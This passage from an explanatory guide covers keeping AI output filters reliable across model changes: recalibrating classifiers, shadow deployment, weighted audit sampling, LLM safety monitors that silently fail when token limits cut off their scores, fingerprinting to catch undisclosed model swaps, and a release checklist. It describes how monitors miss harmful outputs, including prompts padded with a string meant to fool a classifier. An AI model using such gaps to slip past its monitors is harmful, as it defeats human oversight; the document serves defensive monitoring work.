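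When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the language model under their main classifier, they again set its threshold by its flag rate on WildChat. This method controls false alarms but does not measure recall, so they still needed the red-teaming that followed. They instead set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their internal red-team examples.

A retrained filter needs the same check for both kinds of error. When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier under a revised policy, it verified that the new version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research while allowing more harmless requests. Anthropic was changing the classifier rather than the model it guards, but a company that retrains a filter for a new model also needs evidence that lowering one error rate has not raised the other. This check must use outputs that were not used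 in training.

### From shadow deployment to full release

A shadow deployment is harder to run before launch because the new model isn't answering users yet. The company can send it copies of real requests and discard the answers after the filter has scored them, which roughly doubles the computation for that share of traffic. If the model uses tools, the company has to simulate them, or the new model could send a second email or payment. Like Anthropic's month-long shadow deployment, this test measures how often the filter would refuse, but not its recall.

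The first stage of a release has the same limitation. If the invented service gave the new model 1% of its traffic, that would be 100,000 exchanges a day, only one of them harmful. Within a day, the company would see about 260 wrongful blocks instead of the expected 50, but it could take weeks to see enough harmful exchanges to notice the loss of recall. The small share of traffic would still limit the harm, because the damaged filter would release about one harmful output every four days, instead of 26 a day at full traffic.

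Auditors also have to adjust their sampling. Under the earlier audit plan, they read 10,000 of the roughly 50,000 outputs a day that scored just below the threshold, and found about 0.8 misses a day. At full release, the new model would put about 180,000 outputs a day in that range. Reading 10,000 of them would find only about 1 miss a day, even though the filter would be missing five times as many harmful exchanges. The auditors would notice the difference only if they weighted each miss by the number of outputs that each sampled output represents, which has risen from 5 to about 18.

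To keep reading one in five outputs, reviewers would need to read about 36,000 a day, and would find about 3.6 misses. Few companies could sustain that, but a judge could narrow the search, provided the company has measured the judge's error rates on the new model's outputs.

### When the classifier's own model changes

A filter can also fail when the model it checks stays the same, because many classifiers are themselves language models that their developers update. Prompted classifiers are especially vulnerable to this, since a supplier's update can change their classifications or stop them from producing any.

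Leong discovered the second problem by accident in a first screening of language models as safety monitors. Of the 31 models in the results, 12 appeared to give every input, harmful or harmless, the maximum risk score of 1. The test allowed each model only 16 tokens, and the reasoning models among them used these up before writing an answer. Leong's software recorded each empty reply as a score of 1. Leong had first suspected the models' safety training.

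A follow-up test gave three reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. With a 16-token limit, none returned a valid score in 100 trials. With a 500-token limit, each returned 99 or 100 valid scores and separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones almost perfectly. A service whose software recorded an empty reply as "safe" would have released everything at the lower limit, with no error message.

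The necessary limit depends on the text. In further tests on o3, half of the harmless prompts received a score at a limit of about 46 tokens. The harmful prompts, which included a string of characters added to fool a classifier, needed a limit of about 117 tokens for half to receive a score. At 80 tokens, only 13% of the harmful prompts received a score, while the fitted curve implies that nearly all the harmless ones would. A company that tested its monitor only on harmless requests would conclude that 80 tokens was enough. The harmful prompts also differed in length, so the gap may not be due to their harmful content.

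Raising the token limit does not fix every invalid score. When Leong retested several models with a limit of at least 200 tokens, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini returned no valid score for any of 10 harmful prompts. Other replies contained numbers outside the 0-to-1 scale, including one that the software stored as 1,945.

The remedy is to treat a missing or invalid score as a failure of the check:

- Set the token limit using long and difficult harmful exchanges as well as ordinary ones.
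- Accept only a number within the permitted range, and never substitute a default score.
- Retry once with a higher limit, then send the exchange to a different classifier or hold it.
- Count the failures separately for harmful and harmless test exchanges, and raise an alarm if either count increases.

The backup classifier matters because neither blocking nor releasing every unscored exchange works well. If 1% of exchanges in the invented service received no score, blocking them all would stop about 100,000 a day, or 20 times the usual number of wrongful blocks. Releasing them all would let through about one extra harmful exchange a day if failures were equally common for every kind of text, but many more if failures were concentrated among harmful exchanges, as in the o3 test.

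### Detecting an undisclosed model change

An outside auditor's measurements apply to the version the auditor tested. If the company later changes the model without announcing it, the published error rates may be out of date. A business that rents a model has the same problem with its own filter if the supplier changes the model unannounced.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check a model's identity using only its answers. The method is meant to catch resellers that advertise an expensive model and secretly serve a cheaper one. The test questions are about facts at the edge of what a model knows, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. Common facts don't distinguish models because most models know them, and a model's answers about very obscure facts change from one attempt to the next. Between these extremes, a model often repeats an answer that other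 models don't give, which helps identify it even if the answer is wrong.

The method works in three stages:

1. The auditor has the genuine model propose obscure numerical facts, asks each question several times, and keeps those with consistent answers. Where possible, the auditor discards questions that a small, cheap model answers in the same way.
2. The auditor asks the remaining questions again and counts how often the genuine model departs from its stored answers. From this count comes p₀, an upper limit on the model's normal rate of disagreement with itself, at 99% confidence.
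3. The auditor puts the same questions to the suspect interface. If k of its n valid answers differ from the stored ones, the auditor calculates the probability of at least k mismatches when each has probability p₀. A result below 5% means that the interface is inconsistent with the genuine model.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers kept 317 questions, and the model gave inconsistent answers to 1.6% of them. This gives a p₀ of about 4.1%, so an auditor would need about 20 mismatches (6.3%) to conclude that the model was different. The much weaker GPT-4.1 nano produced mismatches on at least 72% of the questions written for each of the six flagship models.

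The main experiment covered 16 models, with 105 to 681 questions for each. The test detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price tier, and raised no false alarms when rerun on the 16 genuine models. In September 2026, the researchers repeated the false alarm check on 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra, and again found none. Even with no false alarms in 44 checks, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 7%. Each audit cost at most $0.67, excluding the work of preparing the questions.

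In a smaller test of 200-question audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 presented as GPT-5.4 failed in 99 of 100 random selections of questions, and GPT-5.4 presented as Sonnet failed in 95. The selections reused the same stored answers, so these were not 100 separate audits.

#### What the fingerprint can miss

The method is weaker at detecting upgrades, which matters because a new version is usually meant to be better than the old one. It missed 13 of 85 substitutions in which the replacement came from a more expensive tier. A stronger model can give many of the same correct answers as the model it replaces. All 13 misses involved small reference models with 115 questions or fewer.

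The test also misses some changes that can affect a filter. Fang and colleagues wanted to avoid accusing honest resellers, so they chose questions whose answers stay the same under different instructions, sampling settings and retrieved documents. A company's model could therefore pass even after new instructions had changed the outputs its filter receives. The standard test also flagged none of nine services that ran quantized versions of a model, although a more sensitive comparison of individual answers distinguished four of them.

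A gradual rollout can also go undetected. In simulations where a reseller sent only some requests to a substitute model, two rounds of questions detected the substitute 95% of the time once it handled between 15% and 55% of requests, depending on the pair of models. An auditor would probably not notice a new version answering 1% of traffic.

The tests repeated over time are the most relevant to a supplier updating a model without notice. All 16 models stayed consistent with their original answers for seven weeks. After nine weeks, the mismatch rate for one large Qwen model had risen from 1.7% to 7.8%, and the researchers found the same change on the developer's official service. They retested 11 models after 179 days, and 10 passed. GLM-5 failed, with its mismatch rate up from 4.2% to 16.5%.

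A result like GLM-5's does not show whether the supplier changed the weights or something else about the service. Fang and colleagues recommend using the test to decide what to investigate, not as proof of which model is running. The auditor should repeat the test with new, private questions and ask the supplier for its change records. Meanwhile, anyone relying on the filter's earlier error rates should measure them again.

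### A release checklist

The company should complete the test-set checks for the most dangerous capabilities before its own staff use the model widely. OpenAI says models with Astra's cybersecurity abilities need safeguards during development as well as before deployment.

The company also has to plan for a return to an earlier model version. It should store each version with its matching filter and threshold, because restoring only the old model could leave that model paired with a probe trained on the new one. After a rollback, auditors should run a repaired filter on the outputs users have already received.

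The figures below are examples that suit the invented service. At least one signatory should be from outside the product team and have the authority to stop the release.

| Evidence required | Delay or roll back if | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| A complete list of changes to the model and filter | Any change has no corresponding test | Head of model engineering |
| At least 430 independent harmful outputs from the new version, with labels | The 95% confidence interval for recall extends below 90% | Head of safety testing |
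| About 50,000 harmless outputs, with extra tests for sensitive subjects | The false positive rate exceeds 0.1%, or doubles in an important subject | Heads of product and safety testing |
| Counts of missing and invalid scores, including on harmful exchanges | The software releases any exchange without a valid score | Head of filter engineering |
| A week of shadow results and a successful rollback rehearsal | Delays exceed the service's limit, or the old version does not work with its filter | Head of operations |
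| Weighted audit results from each stage of the release | Estimated recall falls below 90%, or auditors find a new kind of harmful output that the filter repeatedly misses | Head of audit |
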